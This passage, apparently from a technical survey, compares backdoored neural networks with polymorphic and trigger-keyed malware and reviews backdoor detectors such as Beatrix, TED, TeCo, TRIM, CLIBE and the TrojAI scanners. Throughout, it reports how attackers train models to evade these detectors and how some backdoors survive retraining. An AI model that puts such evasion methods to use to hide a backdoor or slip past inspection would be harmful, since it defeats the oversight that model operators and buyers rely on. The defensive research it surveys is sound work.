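Liu and colleagues got a similar result with a detector that looks for unusual groups among internal values. They gave it a mixture of clean and triggered images, which a real defender might not have. The detector identified the contaminated data for handwritten digits and traffic signs, where images in the same class look much alike. It failed on more varied photos, and a modified version of the attack also evaded it on traffic signs.

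An internal invariant would also be less useful than a virus signature. The same signature works on every infected computer, but two separately trained networks generally arrange their internal values differently, so a region found in one would not help a defender check the other. In theory, a defender may be unable to find any invariant. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) restates the definition of white-box undetectability, under which no efficient procedure can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even given the model's full description. The attacker's secret key stays constant in such a backdoor, but knowing that a key might exist does not help a defender obtain it.

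### What happens when the defender runs the suspect

A polymorphic virus has to decrypt itself before it can spread, so Nachenberg described an infected program as "guaranteed to decrypt itself" when it runs. The file contained everything the virus needed, and the defender could choose when to run it.

A backdoored model doesn't spread, so its backdoor can stay inactive for years while the model answers clean inputs, until the attacker sends a trigger. In all ten image models that Liu and colleagues tested, adding the backdoor left accuracy on clean images the same to a hundredth of a percentage point. Maps of which parts of a clean image influenced the answer were also identical before and after. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance that an unrelated image would activate the backdoor at 2⁻³² in their usual setting, or about one in 4.3 billion. A test on 10,000 clean images would therefore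 have about a one in 430,000 chance of activating it at least once.

Other backdoors do leave traces. Hong and colleagues note that poisoning often has side effects that a defender can use, although their own attack, which alters a model's weights directly, did not show the ones they checked for. *Noise-Response Analysis* proposes examining how a model responds to noise, which takes a few seconds, compared with about 1.3 hours for Neural Cleanse. Running a model can produce clues, but it doesn't necessarily expose a backdoor the way decryption exposes a virus.

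| | Polymorphic virus | Input-specific backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The encryption and the decryption routine | The trigger |
| What stays constant | The decrypted body, including the mutation engine | The model, usually the attacker's rule, and sometimes the output or a pattern of internal values |
| Where the malicious part sits | In every infected file | In the model, which needs a trigger from outside |
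| Who makes the copies | The virus, whenever it infects a file | The attacker, who computes a trigger for each input |
| What the defender can collect | Complete samples, and more by letting the virus infect test files | The model, plus any triggered inputs the attacker has already sent |

In one respect, a known backdoored model is easier to recognise than even the simplest virus. Everyone who downloads it receives the same file, so a checksum (a short number computed from the file's contents) will identify it unless someone has retrained or altered it. An input-specific attack varies the trigger from one input to the next, whereas a polymorphic virus varies the file that carries the malicious code.

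### Malware that waits for a condition or a key

Some malware does nothing suspicious until a particular condition is met, which makes it more like a backdoored model than a typical polymorphic virus is. Malware researchers also call this condition a "trigger". The Michelangelo virus delivered its payload only on 6 March, but it had to copy itself during the rest of the year, which gave scanners something to find. Malware that doesn't spread can stay completely inactive until its trigger occurs.

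*Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) presents a tool that makes a program follow paths it would not normally take. The tool tracks information the program reads from outside, such as the date, a file or a network message. Whenever the program makes a decision based on that information, the tool saves a snapshot. It later returns to the snapshot, changes the information so that the decision goes the other way, and lets the program continue.

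The Blaster worm, for example, launched an attack on other computers only if the day was later than the 15th and the month was August or later. Running it in an ordinary emulator on 1 January would not trigger the attack. Moser and colleagues' tool changes the day to one after the 15th, reaches the check on the month, and changes the month to August or later, which triggers the attack. It can also report the dates that would trigger it.

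The tool was tested on 308 malware samples from an antivirus company, and 172 of them made decisions based on the tracked information. Exploring the other outcomes of those decisions increased the amount of code examined by more than 10% in 151 samples, and more than tripled it in 43. The largest increase, to about 35 times the code examined in a single run, came from a version of the Plexus worm that ran its payload only if its file name contained a particular string. A single run therefore missed a substantial amount of code in almost half of the 308 samples.

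The number of paths can double with every decision, and 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths when the tool reached its 100-second time limit. The tool also could not reverse a one-way hash, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to run backwards. A program can check for the right input without revealing it by storing that input's hash and comparing it with the hash of whatever it receives.

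Trigger inversion is roughly the equivalent of this method for models, since it searches for an input that makes the model behave differently. But a network has far more paths than a program. Many networks consist largely of neurons that either output zero or pass their value on, and 1,000 such neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰¹. The result is also harder to interpret. If a program attacks other computers when an analyst forces it down a hidden path, it is almost certainly malicious. A small change that makes a model label one dog as a cat may be a trigger or an ordinary adversarial example of the kind that exists in clean models. Neural Cleanse avoided this ambiguity by requiring the same small change to work on every image, but a non-reusable trigger does not meet that requirement.

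Some malware goes further and encrypts its payload with a key that it doesn't carry. The malware derives the decryption key from features of the intended victim's computer, so the payload stays encrypted everywhere else. MITRE's *Execution Guardrails*, part of a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, calls this environmental keying.

Gauss, malware that the antivirus company Kaspersky investigated in 2012, had an encrypted payload. According to Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* (2012), the key depended on folder names on the target machine, and a stored hash let the program check whether it had found the right ones. An emulator without those folder names could run Gauss perfectly and never decrypt the payload. Kaspersky's researchers tried millions of combinations without success, then published some of the encrypted data and asked cryptographers for help.

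Among these examples, Gauss is the closest to an untriggered backdoor, because in both cases the defender has the malicious object but lacks the information that activates it. However, Kaspersky could see that part of the Gauss file was encrypted and so knew to investigate it, whereas a backdoor in a model's weights may have no separate section that stands out. The key to Gauss also existed on the victim's own computer, so someone with access to the right machine could have watched the payload decrypt. With an input-specific backdoor, the victim first receives a working trigger when the attacker uses it. The model's operator can observe the backdoor acting at that point, but cannot choose when this happens and has to pick that one input out from all the others.

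### Where researchers make the comparison themselves

*LoneNeuron* describes its triggers as "polymorphic" in its title. It defines a sample-specific trigger as one that differs from image to image, and a polymorphic trigger as one that can take many forms on the same image. By these definitions, an input-specific attack may or may not also be polymorphic. The trigger in the digit-sum example is not, because each number has exactly one correct fifth digit.

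Liu and colleagues do not develop the term into an analogy, and none of the paper's 116 references is about polymorphic viruses. Yet the word fits better than they claim, because their attack keeps a constant internal pattern under a changing surface, much as a polymorphic virus keeps a constant body under changing encryption. The resemblance ends when a defender runs the model on clean images, since the pattern does not appear. Unlike most backdoors, theirs changes the model's code, which a careful reader might notice. But only 21.8% of the practitioners in their survey who had used other people's models said they inspected the code by hand.

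*Noise-Response Analysis* borrows its terms more loosely. It calls backdoors "structural malware" and describes fingerprinting them, but the fingerprint is a model's response to noise, and the method doesn't depend on how viruses work.

Hong and colleagues, by contrast, argue from a comparison with software. Suppose a company orders a program from an outside developer and receives only the binary, the compiled version that a computer runs. Scanners can recognise malicious code that is already catalogued, and other tools can delete code that never runs, but no automatic tool can find every new backdoor. They support this by citing a note by Evans on the impossibility of virus detection. They expect the same limit to apply to neural networks, because these can also compute arbitrary functions.

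They think backdoors are more like malicious software than like adversarial examples. Someone making an adversarial example might be able to change 1,024 pixels by at most 3% each, and researchers have proved that some defences work within such limits. A malicious trainer can change millions or even trillions of parameters by any amount.

The argument is stronger evidence that detection is difficult than that it is impossible. Proofs like Cohen's apply to programs in general, which can run for any length of time. Hong and colleagues point out that some recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, are equally general. But an ordinary image classifier performs a fixed number of calculations on a finite set of possible images. With unlimited time, a defender could record its output for every image, although there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.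 Hong and colleagues also cite a more relevant result, that verifying a network is NP-hard. This resembles what Spinellis proved about viruses of limited length. Neither result rules out detectors that work well on most real cases, as antivirus products do.

Hong and colleagues also believe that no defence can stop every backdoor, but that for each backdoored network, some defence can detect the backdoor. Cohen made almost the same two claims about viruses. The second claim is easy to satisfy for one fixed network, since a detector could recognise that network's file, and it offers little help to someone examining a model for the first time.

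Models have one remedy that binaries lack, which is retraining on clean data. Hong and colleagues accept that enough retraining will remove any backdoor, because in the limit it amounts to training the model from scratch. But retraining can substantially reduce accuracy, which fell by between 3% and 15% when Liu and colleagues retrained entire image classifiers on a set of 35,000 images.

Hong and colleagues' comparison with binaries concerns the problem of inspecting something that an untrusted person has made. It does not depend on triggers that vary, since they tested four fixed patterns. Instead of relying on inspection, they suggest that the trainer supply a cryptographic proof of having followed the agreed training procedure, though they said in 2022 that nobody could yet do this efficiently. The nearest software equivalent is probably a check that a binary was compiled from the source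 code its developer published.

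## Detecting triggered inputs while the model runs

A backdoor can stay hidden during ordinary use, but it has to act when the attacker sends a trigger. Several detectors therefore examine each input as the model processes it, much as antivirus software monitors programs running on the real machine. STRIP did this, but it missed triggers that stopped working after blending. Most newer detectors don't need triggers to have anything in common. The defender records how the model processes clean inputs, and the detector flags any input that the model processes differently.

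### Beatrix and normal activity within a class

Beatrix is the detector Ma and colleagues were promoting when they compared older defences on traffic signs. It compares the model's internal values for each input with those for clean images of the class the model has just chosen. If a triggered photo of a dog is labelled "cat", its values still differ somewhat from those of real cat photos. This method doesn't require inputs to share the same trigger.

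A layer of an image network contains many channels. Each channel responds to some feature, such as an edge or a texture, and produces a value called an activation for each position in the image. A Gram matrix records how active each channel is and which channels are active in the same places. If v_ik is the activation of channel i at position k, the entry for channels i and j is

G_ij = Σ_k v_ik · v_jk

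Suppose a layer has only two channels, A and B, and four positions (the numbers are invented):

```
                       A          B          A·A   A·B   B·B
clean cat photo        2 2 0 0    1 1 0 0     8     4     2
triggered dog photo    2 2 0 0    0 0 1 1     8     0     2
```

Each channel is equally active in both photos, so checking the channels separately would not reveal the trigger. But A and B are active in the same places in the cat photo and in different places in the triggered one, so the A·B entry falls from 4 to 0.

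Beatrix also calculates higher-order versions of the matrix. For order p, it raises every activation to the power p, multiplies and adds as before, and takes the p-th root of the result. This gives more weight to strong activations. For example, a channel with activations of 3 and 1 scores about 10 at the first order, as does a channel with two activations of 2.24, but at the second order they score 9.1 and 7.1. Ma and colleagues found little benefit in going beyond the fourth order.

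To learn what is normal for a class, the defender runs clean images of that class through the model and calculates the median and the MAD of every entry, the same two statistics that Neural Cleanse uses for trigger sizes. The normal range extends 10 MADs on either side of the median. An entry within the range scores zero. An entry outside it scores its distance from the nearest limit, divided by that limit. For the triggered photo above, the calculation might be:

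| Entry | Median for clean cats | MAD | Normal range | Triggered photo | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A·A | 8 | 0.2 | 6 to 10 | 8 | 0 |
| A·B | 4 | 0.1 | 3 to 5 | 0 | (3 − 0) / 3 = 1 |
| B·B | 2 | 0.1 | 1 to 3 | 2 | 0 |

The photo's score is the average deviation, about 0.33, while the clean cat photo scores zero. As with STRIP, the defender sets the alarm threshold by scoring clean images, here ones that were not used to calculate the ranges.

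Gram matrices also help when triggered inputs have nearly the same average activations as clean ones, which is a problem for spectral signatures. If x is a vector of activations with mean μ and covariance S (a matrix that records how the activations vary together), the expected Gram matrix is

E[xxᵀ] = μμᵀ + S

Two groups of inputs can therefore have the same average activations and still differ in their Gram matrices, because S differs.

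### How well Beatrix works

Ma and colleagues gave Beatrix 30 clean images per class and access to the model's activations. They then tested it on Nguyen and Tran's attack, with triggers on half of the test images. It found 99.8% of the triggered traffic signs, and 99.8% of its alarms were correct. The F1 score combines these two measures:

F1 = 2 × found × correct alarms / (found + correct alarms)

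Beatrix's F1 score was 99.8% on traffic signs, 97.2% on small photos, and 98.7% for Li and colleagues' attack on ImageNet photos.

The paper's headline result is lower because it measures a different task: identifying which class the attacker targeted, after processing a batch of clean and triggered inputs. On input-specific backdoors, Beatrix had an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. It identified the targeted class by measuring how far the inputs it had flagged in each class differed from the rest of that class. Its results correspond to finding 41 of the 43 attacked traffic-sign classes, with six false alarms.

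The 36.9% is the score of SCAn, the detector from *Demon in the Variant* and the best of the earlier methods that identify attacked classes. MNTD scored 69.4%, but it detects only whether a model as a whole has a backdoor, so its score is not directly comparable. Beatrix does outperform earlier methods, but the size of the gap depends on the task and the method it is compared with.

Beatrix needs little clean data. It could identify the attacked class with eight clean images per class, or when five of the 30 images contained hidden triggers. It was less successful with text. In one attack, a language model wrote an extra sentence to suit each comment as the trigger. Beatrix caught 75.2% of these comments at a false positive rate of 5%.

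An attacker who knows about Beatrix and controls training can weaken it. Ma and colleagues simulated this on small photos, with the detector set to a 1% false positive rate. The strongest evasion attempt they reported in full reduced detection to 14.0%, but the model's clean accuracy fell to 69.5%, which a buyer would probably notice. A milder version is more worrying because it reduced detection to 51.7% while keeping clean accuracy at 89.8%, compared with 93.9% for the same attack without evasion. The milder attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

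### Following an input through the layers

Beatrix examines activations at one point in the network. If a trigger makes the model classify a photo of a dog as a cat, the photo's activations resemble those of other dogs in early layers and those of cats in later ones, so the change across layers may also reveal the trigger. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a detector, TED, that tracks this change.

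The defender first stores the activations of clean images from every class. When a new input arrives, TED sorts the stored images at each layer by how close their activations are to the input's. It then records the position of the first image that belongs to the predicted class. For two photos that the model labels "cat", the positions might be:

```
layer                   1     2     3     4     5
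clean cat photo         3     2     1     1     1
triggered dog photo    41    38    30     6     1
```

At the first layer, 40 stored images are closer to the triggered photo than any cat is, but by the last layer its nearest neighbour is a cat. TED uses the nearest cat's position in this ranking because layers contain different numbers of values, so raw distances aren't comparable between them. A standard outlier detector learns the sequences of positions that clean images produce and flags unusual ones.

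On Nguyen and Tran's attack, TED detected 98.0% of triggered traffic signs with no false alarms, and Beatrix detected 99.8%. However, Mo and colleagues' scores for Beatrix are identical to those Ma and colleagues had already published, so the two detectors may not have been tested on the same models.

Mo and colleagues also tested an attack whose triggers were input-specific, non-reusable and effective only on images from one class. TED detected every triggered image in tests on digits, small photos and traffic signs. Beatrix detected 82.5%, 90.0% and 100% of them, respectively.

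Among images that carried a trigger but belonged to a class the trigger didn't affect, Beatrix also flagged 46.65% of small photos and 62.55% of traffic signs. Mo and colleagues count these as false alarms. An operator might disagree, since an honest user has no reason to add a trigger, even one that doesn't work. On ordinary images, Beatrix's false positive rate was only about 4%. The triggered digits that Beatrix missed are better evidence of a weakness than these flagged images.

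TED has so far performed worse outside images. When Mo and colleagues tried it on language models that detect abusive posts, it caught more than 90% of triggered posts but also flagged about 20% of clean ones. The triggers in that test were fixed words, which should be easier to detect than input-specific triggers.

### Choosing the right layer

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) also compares activations across layers, but focuses on finding the layers where clean and triggered inputs differ most. The defender averages the activations of clean images in each class to get a typical activation vector c_l for each layer l, then measures the cosine similarity between c_l and an input's activations a_l(x). A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

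As clean images pass through the second half of the network, their similarity to their own class rises. The method finds the layer with the biggest rise and adds up an input's similarities there and in the two layers before it:

s(x) = Σ_l cos(a_l(x), c_l)

The method flags an input if s(x) is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for clean images. For instance, if that average is 2.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, it flags any input with s(x) below 2.45.

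Jebreel and colleagues used 1,000 clean photos and 1,263 clean traffic signs. Their method detected about 99% of triggered photos and all triggered signs for both Nguyen and Tran's attack and Li and colleagues' attack. It wrongly flagged just over 1% of clean photos and about 5% of clean signs.

Detection depended heavily on the choice of layer. For Nguyen and Tran's attack on small photos, using only the eighth of the network's ten layers caught 99.65% of triggered images, while using only the tenth caught 2.36%. By the last layer, the backdoor has already made the triggered image look like a member of the attacker's chosen class.

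Some older detectors may have failed partly because they examined the wrong layer. When Jebreel and colleagues applied SCAn to the layers their method selected, its detection rate for a fixed trigger on traffic signs rose from 46.05% to 86.19%.

Both research groups also simulated attackers who knew about the detector. Mo and colleagues tried three ways of training a model to evade TED, but TED still detected every triggered input. A fourth method, which corrupted the training labels, reduced detection to 50%, but the model correctly classified only half of the clean images in the target class. All four tests used handwritten digits, the simplest of their data sets.

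Jebreel and colleagues' method still caught 94.2% of triggered photos when the attacker gave up about one percentage point of clean accuracy. When the attacker went slightly further, detection fell to 24.2% and clean accuracy to 80.0%. The test used a fixed trigger, so it is not known how well the method would detect an input-specific attack designed to evade it.

### Changing the input and comparing the answers

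Someone who uses a model through an online service usually can't see its activations. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, a detection method that uses only the labels the model returns and doesn't need clean images to learn from.

TeCo applies 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, each at up to five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level at which the model's label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. It then calculates the standard deviation of these levels. With four kinds of corruption, the results might be:

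```
                   noise   blur   fog   compression   standard deviation
clean photo          3       3     4        3                0.4
triggered photo      1       6     2        6                2.3
```

TeCo measures how severe each type of corruption must be before the model's prediction changes. That severity tends to be about the same across corruption types for a clean image, but it varies more for a triggered one because a trigger may survive heavy blurring but fail with a little noise. Unlike STRIP, TeCo doesn't mix in a second image, which probably helps it detect non-reusable triggers.

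Liu and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They tested two network architectures on each of five image collections. TeCo's AUROC ranged from 0.811 to 0.990 on Nguyen and Tran's attack and from 0.868 to 0.983 on Li and colleagues' attack. On Nguyen and Tran's attack, STRIP scored below 0.5 in nine of the ten tests, so it usually gave triggered images less suspicious scores than clean ones. It reached 0.944 in the tenth, and Liu and colleagues concluded that its performance depends partly on the architecture.

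FreqDetector, which doesn't use the model, did even better on Nguyen and Tran's attack, scoring between 0.925 and 1 and beating TeCo in nine of the ten tests. It looks for traces that triggers leave in an image's frequencies, the mix of fine and coarse detail. Triggers that differ from image to image can evidently still leave similar traces. But FreqDetector was close to chance on WaNet's warped images, with scores from 0.426 to 0.655, while TeCo's lowest score on them was 0.888.

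AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but a working detector also needs a threshold. Without clean data, a defender using TeCo has to guess one. When Liu and colleagues used the same threshold throughout, accuracy averaged about 79% and ranged from 65% to 92%, depending on the images and the type of network. Working without clean data therefore hurts detection more in practice than the AUROC figures suggest.

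TeCo is also vulnerable to an attacker who trains the model to evade it. For Li and colleagues' attack on small photos, this training lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.868 to 0.591. The model lost about three percentage points of accuracy on clean images, and the attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time. The same approach was much less effective on two other image datasets, where TeCo's AUROC was still about 0.91.

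### Scaling pixels or parameters

SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC flag inputs whose predictions are unusually stable. SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values by increasing amounts and checks whether the model keeps giving the same label. A clean image soon becomes hard to recognise, while a strong trigger may still determine the label. Like TeCo, SCALE-UP requires only the ability to send altered images to the model.

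IBD-PSC changes the model instead of the image. It scales up parameters in the network's batch normalisation layers, which adjust the range of activations, and checks whether the model remains confident in its original prediction. This requires a copy of the model that the defender can alter. Neither method searches for a shared pattern, but both assume that a trigger's effect withstands the change better than the effect of ordinary image content.

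In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC and Beatrix against a new attack. Beatrix and IBD-PSC typically detected less than 10% of triggered inputs. SCALE-UP detected more, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its aggressive settings. They were promoting the attack and so had an interest in showing that defences fail, but the result is still a serious reason for concern about Beatrix.

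Their trigger is the same faint pattern in every image. Beatrix missed most uses of it, although it caught nearly all of Nguyen and Tran's varying triggers. When a detector compares an input's activations with normal ones, its success may depend less on how much triggers vary than on how far they push the activations outside the normal range.

### Finding and removing triggers using only queries

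*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) presents TRIM, a method that tries to remove the trigger so that the model can still give the right answer, much as an antivirus product might repair an infected file rather than delete it. TRIM doesn't need clean images or access to the model's internals.

TRIM divides the image into regions with a general-purpose segmentation model. It then removes one region at a time, fills the gap with plausible content and runs the classifier again. If the label changes, the region may contain a trigger. Finally, TRIM fills in all the suspicious regions together and submits the repaired image to the classifier.

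Removing a cat's head could change the label too, so TRIM ignores regions above a certain size, normally a quarter of the image. It also stores a description of each region it tests and reuses the result if a later region looks similar enough. After 1,000 small photos, about 10% of regions still needed the full test.

This store works rather like a list of virus signatures that the defender builds up automatically. Input-specific triggers are less likely to match it, but a region without a match still goes through the full test, so the lack of a match should mainly slow detection down. The paper also explains that these triggers were its hardest case because they are hard to isolate in separate regions, which is probably the more important reason. Nguyen and Tran's patterns can be spread over much of an image, and removing one piece may not change the label.

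Even so, TRIM did better on this attack than the three other defences in the comparison, which left attack success rates between 21.60% and 47.30%. TRIM reduced the model's accuracy on clean inputs from 90.56% to 86.03%.

Researchers have tested all five of the following methods on Nguyen and Tran's attack with the same collection of small photos:

| Method | What the defender must see | Clean images needed | Result on triggered images |
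|---|---|---|---|
| Beatrix | Activations | 30 per class | Found 99.0% |
| TED | Activations in many layers | Some from every class | Found 91.6% |
| Layer-wise analysis | Activations in many layers | 1,000 in total | Found 99.1% |
| TeCo | The label only | None | AUROC of 0.811 or 0.905, depending on the network |
| TRIM | The label only | None | Attack success fell from 98.12% to 16.34% |

The models differed between papers, so a gap of a few percentage points means little, but the three methods that use activations seem more reliable here than the two that use only labels. A customer of a closed service has the weakest protection unless the company that runs the model also runs the detector.

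### Waiting for a triggered input

All these methods can act only once a triggered input arrives, so a year without alarms could mean that the model is sound or that the attacker has not used the backdoor yet.

Some detectors also need to see several triggered inputs before they become reliable. SCAn needs roughly 50, according to Ma and colleagues, who point out that an attacker could get past a login system dozens of times in the meantime. Beatrix, TED and TeCo judge each input separately, so they can flag the first triggered input.

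The defender of a classifier has an advantage over a behaviour blocker, which has to stop a suspicious program that is already running on the user's machine. A classifier's answer does no harm until a person or another system acts on it, so the operator can hold it back until the check is complete, if there is time. The delay depends on the detector. Beatrix took about 35 microseconds per traffic sign. TeCo may need 75 extra queries per image, and TRIM can take almost six seconds to fill in a region with its highest-quality method, although a simpler one takes about 0.02 seconds.

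Liu and colleagues suggest passing the inputs that a detector catches to other defences that can analyse or repair the model. The operator could not learn from one non-reusable trigger how to generate others. But a genuine alarm shows that the model has a backdoor, so the operator can withdraw the model without working out how the attacker makes the triggers.

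## Examining a model before it is used

Checking a model before it is used would be safer than waiting for a triggered input, but the defender then has no trigger to work with. With a polymorphic virus, running the infected program in an emulator was enough to reveal the virus's body. Researchers have tried to get a similar result from models by searching for triggers, disturbing the weights until a backdoor activates, and looking for statistical traces of a backdoor in the weights.

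### Searching for a shared effect inside the model

Neural Cleanse misses non-reusable triggers because it searches for one small pattern that works on every image. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), which uses "Trojan" to mean a backdoor, moved the search from pixels to features, the values the network computes from an image. Its method, FeatureRE, still relies on triggered images having something in common, but only in their features.

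Suppose a layer has just three features (the numbers are invented):

```
               clean      with its own trigger
dog photo      2 1 4      9 1 3
ship photo     1 5 0      9 4 1
lorry photo    3 2 2      9 2 2
```

The triggered photos all have different features, but the first value is always 9. In geometric terms, they lie on a hyperplane, a flat surface defined by one linear equation. FeatureRE looks for a surface like this and for a way of changing images that moves them onto it. If φ(x) stands for the features of image x, it is roughly trying to find a transformation T and a hyperplane H such that

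φ(T(x)) ∈ H and f(T(x)) = y for nearly all clean images x

Here f is the model and y is the label under suspicion. T can change each image differently, whereas Neural Cleanse has to apply the same mask and pattern to every image. Without another restriction, T could turn every photo into a picture of a cat if y were "cat". The changed images must therefore share an effect inside the model, rather than a pattern.

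Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) argued in *UNICORN* that earlier methods each assumed a particular way of constructing triggers. A sticker, for example, is easy to describe as a set of pixels, but a colour filter is easier to describe as an operation on the whole image. Wang and colleagues defined the search for triggers in different spaces and built one framework to cover them. According to Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, a later method, BTI-DBF, makes searches in feature space more efficient and more sensitive.

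These methods could work on input-specific triggers if the triggers produce a common effect before the last layers. In the last layers, triggered images already look like ordinary members of the attacker's chosen class. Ordinary training may produce this common effect, but it is not guaranteed to.

### Disturbing the weights until the backdoor activates

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIBE*, avoided searching for the trigger. They studied text classifiers with triggers such as a writing style or sentence structure, which are hard to express as a formula. They assumed a defender who runs a model-sharing site and has no examples of triggered text.

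CLIBE makes small changes to the model's weights instead of its inputs. The neurons responsible for a backdoor are usually inactive on clean text, but a suitable change to the weights can activate them without the trigger. Changing the weights can also make a clean model mislabel a few sentences, but the change is less likely to affect other sentences in the same way.

The method takes each pair of labels in turn, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". It picks a few toxic sentences and adjusts the weights in one layer until the model labels them non-toxic, while limiting the size of the adjustment. It then runs the altered model on other toxic sentences and calculates for each one

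LD = score for "non-toxic" − highest score for any other label

These are the raw scores that the model later converts into probabilities. For five sentences, the results might be:

```
backdoored model:   4.1    3.9    4.0    4.2    4.0
clean model:        3.8   -2.5    0.7   -4.1    1.9
```

In the backdoored model, the change affects all five sentences almost equally. CLIBE measures the spread of these values by their entropy and flags the model if the entropy for any pair of labels is below a fixed threshold.

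Zeng and colleagues tested their detector, CLIBE, on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean models that classified sentiment, toxicity or news topics. Its average F1 score was above 0.95 for backdoors that worked on text from any class. Weaker backdoors were harder to find, and CLIBE detected about 80% of them when the attack success rate fell to 82%. Contaminating a fifth of the reference sentences with triggers made little difference. The researchers also report that CLIBE withstood three kinds of attempt to evade it.

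CLIBE resembles the tool by Moser and colleagues that forced malware down paths it would not normally take. Neither method requires the analyst to guess the input that triggers the hidden behaviour. But a program forced down a hidden path still runs the attacker's own instructions, whereas CLIBE alters the model it examines, so the behaviour it observes is only indirect evidence about the model the attacker supplied.

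Zeng and colleagues studied a simplified two-layer network and proved that, under their assumptions, some small change to the weights makes a backdoored network give the target label to inputs from the other class, but no small change does this to a clean network. For ordinary language classifiers, the evidence for this difference is experimental.

The tests included triggers whose wording varied from one text to another. But a writing style or sentence structure can still be reused, so the results do not show how well CLIBE would detect triggers that work on only one input. It has a better chance than Neural Cleanse because it does not have to reconstruct the trigger, only find a change to the weights that has the same effect on many inputs.

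### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for statistical differences between the weights of backdoored and clean models without running any inputs through them, much as static heuristics look for suspicious instructions in a program without running it. A typical detector summarises the weights in each layer, for instance by their average and spread, and learns from known clean and backdoored models which summaries are suspicious.

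Comparing two models weight by weight does not work well, because reordering the neurons within a layer rearranges the weights without changing the model's outputs. A useful summary of the weights therefore has to stay the same when the neurons are reordered.

The signal also gets weaker as models grow. Suppose a backdoor shifts 5,000 weights by one standard deviation each, and a detector checks the average of all the weights. In a network with a million weights, the average moves by five times its normal random variation, but in one with seven billion it moves by only 0.06 times, which is too little to notice. Real detectors use better statistics than a single average, but they have the same problem.

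A backdoor can also be in the model's architecture, the plan of which operations it performs and in what order. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) explains that trigger inversion and pruning rarely address this kind. It cites an experiment by Langford and colleagues, who reset all of a model's weights and retrained it on clean images. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for a *BadNets* backdoor. In a user study by the same group, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the added component.

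Scanning the architecture is probably the closest equivalent to scanning a program file. Childress and colleagues report that the commercial scanner Guardian examined 4.47 million model versions on the sharing site Hugging Face and flagged 51,700 models for some kind of problem. A few contained components that looked like architectural backdoors, but nobody has publicly shown that these can be activated.

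### The TrojAI tests

IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, ran a programme called TrojAI to test how well such methods work on finished models. The programme began in 2020 and published its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues), in January 2026. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and backdoored models. NIST published the scores on a leaderboard that outside researchers could also enter.

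The first rounds used image classifiers. Later ones added models that analysed text, detected objects, played simple games or looked for malware in PDF files, and large language models followed in 2024. Detectors had limited time to examine each model. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the second-round limit as 600 seconds.

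Reese and colleagues concluded that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as models became larger. Weight analysis was faster and did best on small models when the defender had known examples for comparison. On large, complicated models, a backdoor's traces were too faint to be statistically significant.

Inversion takes far more computation. A backdoor may affect only one class, so a scanner has to consider every pair of original and target labels as well as every target label by itself. For N labels, that makes

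N + N(N − 1) = N² searches

Scanning a model with 23 labels for a trigger requires 529 searches, and scanning one with 1,000 labels requires a million. Neural Cleanse could not finish a 23-label TrojAI model in 15 hours. Shen and colleagues' scanner, K-Arm, runs every search briefly, then spends most of its time on those where the trigger is shrinking fastest. It can still return to the others, in case the right search started slowly. K-Arm led the TrojAI leaderboard in the first four rounds, and its accuracy was 31% better than that of Neural Cleanse.

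K-Arm searches for one pattern that works on all the images in a class, or on all classes. Its success is therefore good evidence that inversion can find reusable triggers, but it does not show that inversion can find non-reusable ones.

Keeping the test models hidden mattered because a detector can overfit, which means it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not apply elsewhere. If the same software produced all the example models, a detector might learn to recognise the software rather than the backdoors. Antivirus reviews had a cruder version of this problem when a company added search strings only for the samples a reviewer was going to use. Hidden models prevent that kind of cheating, but a detector can still overfit if they are too similar to the published ones. Reese and colleagues treat detector overfitting as a research problem in its own right. They also found that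 a technique that worked on images often failed on text and took a lot of work to adapt.

Some clean models have weaknesses that look like backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans and give the example of a model that has learned to associate cows with grass. Shen and colleagues found another in a clean TrojAI model that classified invented traffic signs. Adding a small pattern to one sign made the model mistake it for another, because the pattern resembled the symbol in the middle of the second sign. Neural Cleanse reported this model as backdoored.

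K-Arm searches in both directions to help distinguish a planted backdoor from a natural similarity between two signs. If the signs are naturally similar, a small change should turn either one into the other, whereas a planted backdoor usually works in only one direction. This check reduces false alarms, but a buyer might still want to know about a natural weakness, since someone could exploit it even if nobody planted it. Virus scanners rarely face this difficulty, because a clean program does not start infecting files by accident.

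### Finding triggers in language models

Reese and colleagues were much more pessimistic about large language models. They wrote that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". A trigger might be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation rather than a particular word.

Even short fixed triggers are hard to find by testing every possible input. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many models have more than 32,000 of them. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token sequences, and testing a billion per second would take roughly a million years.

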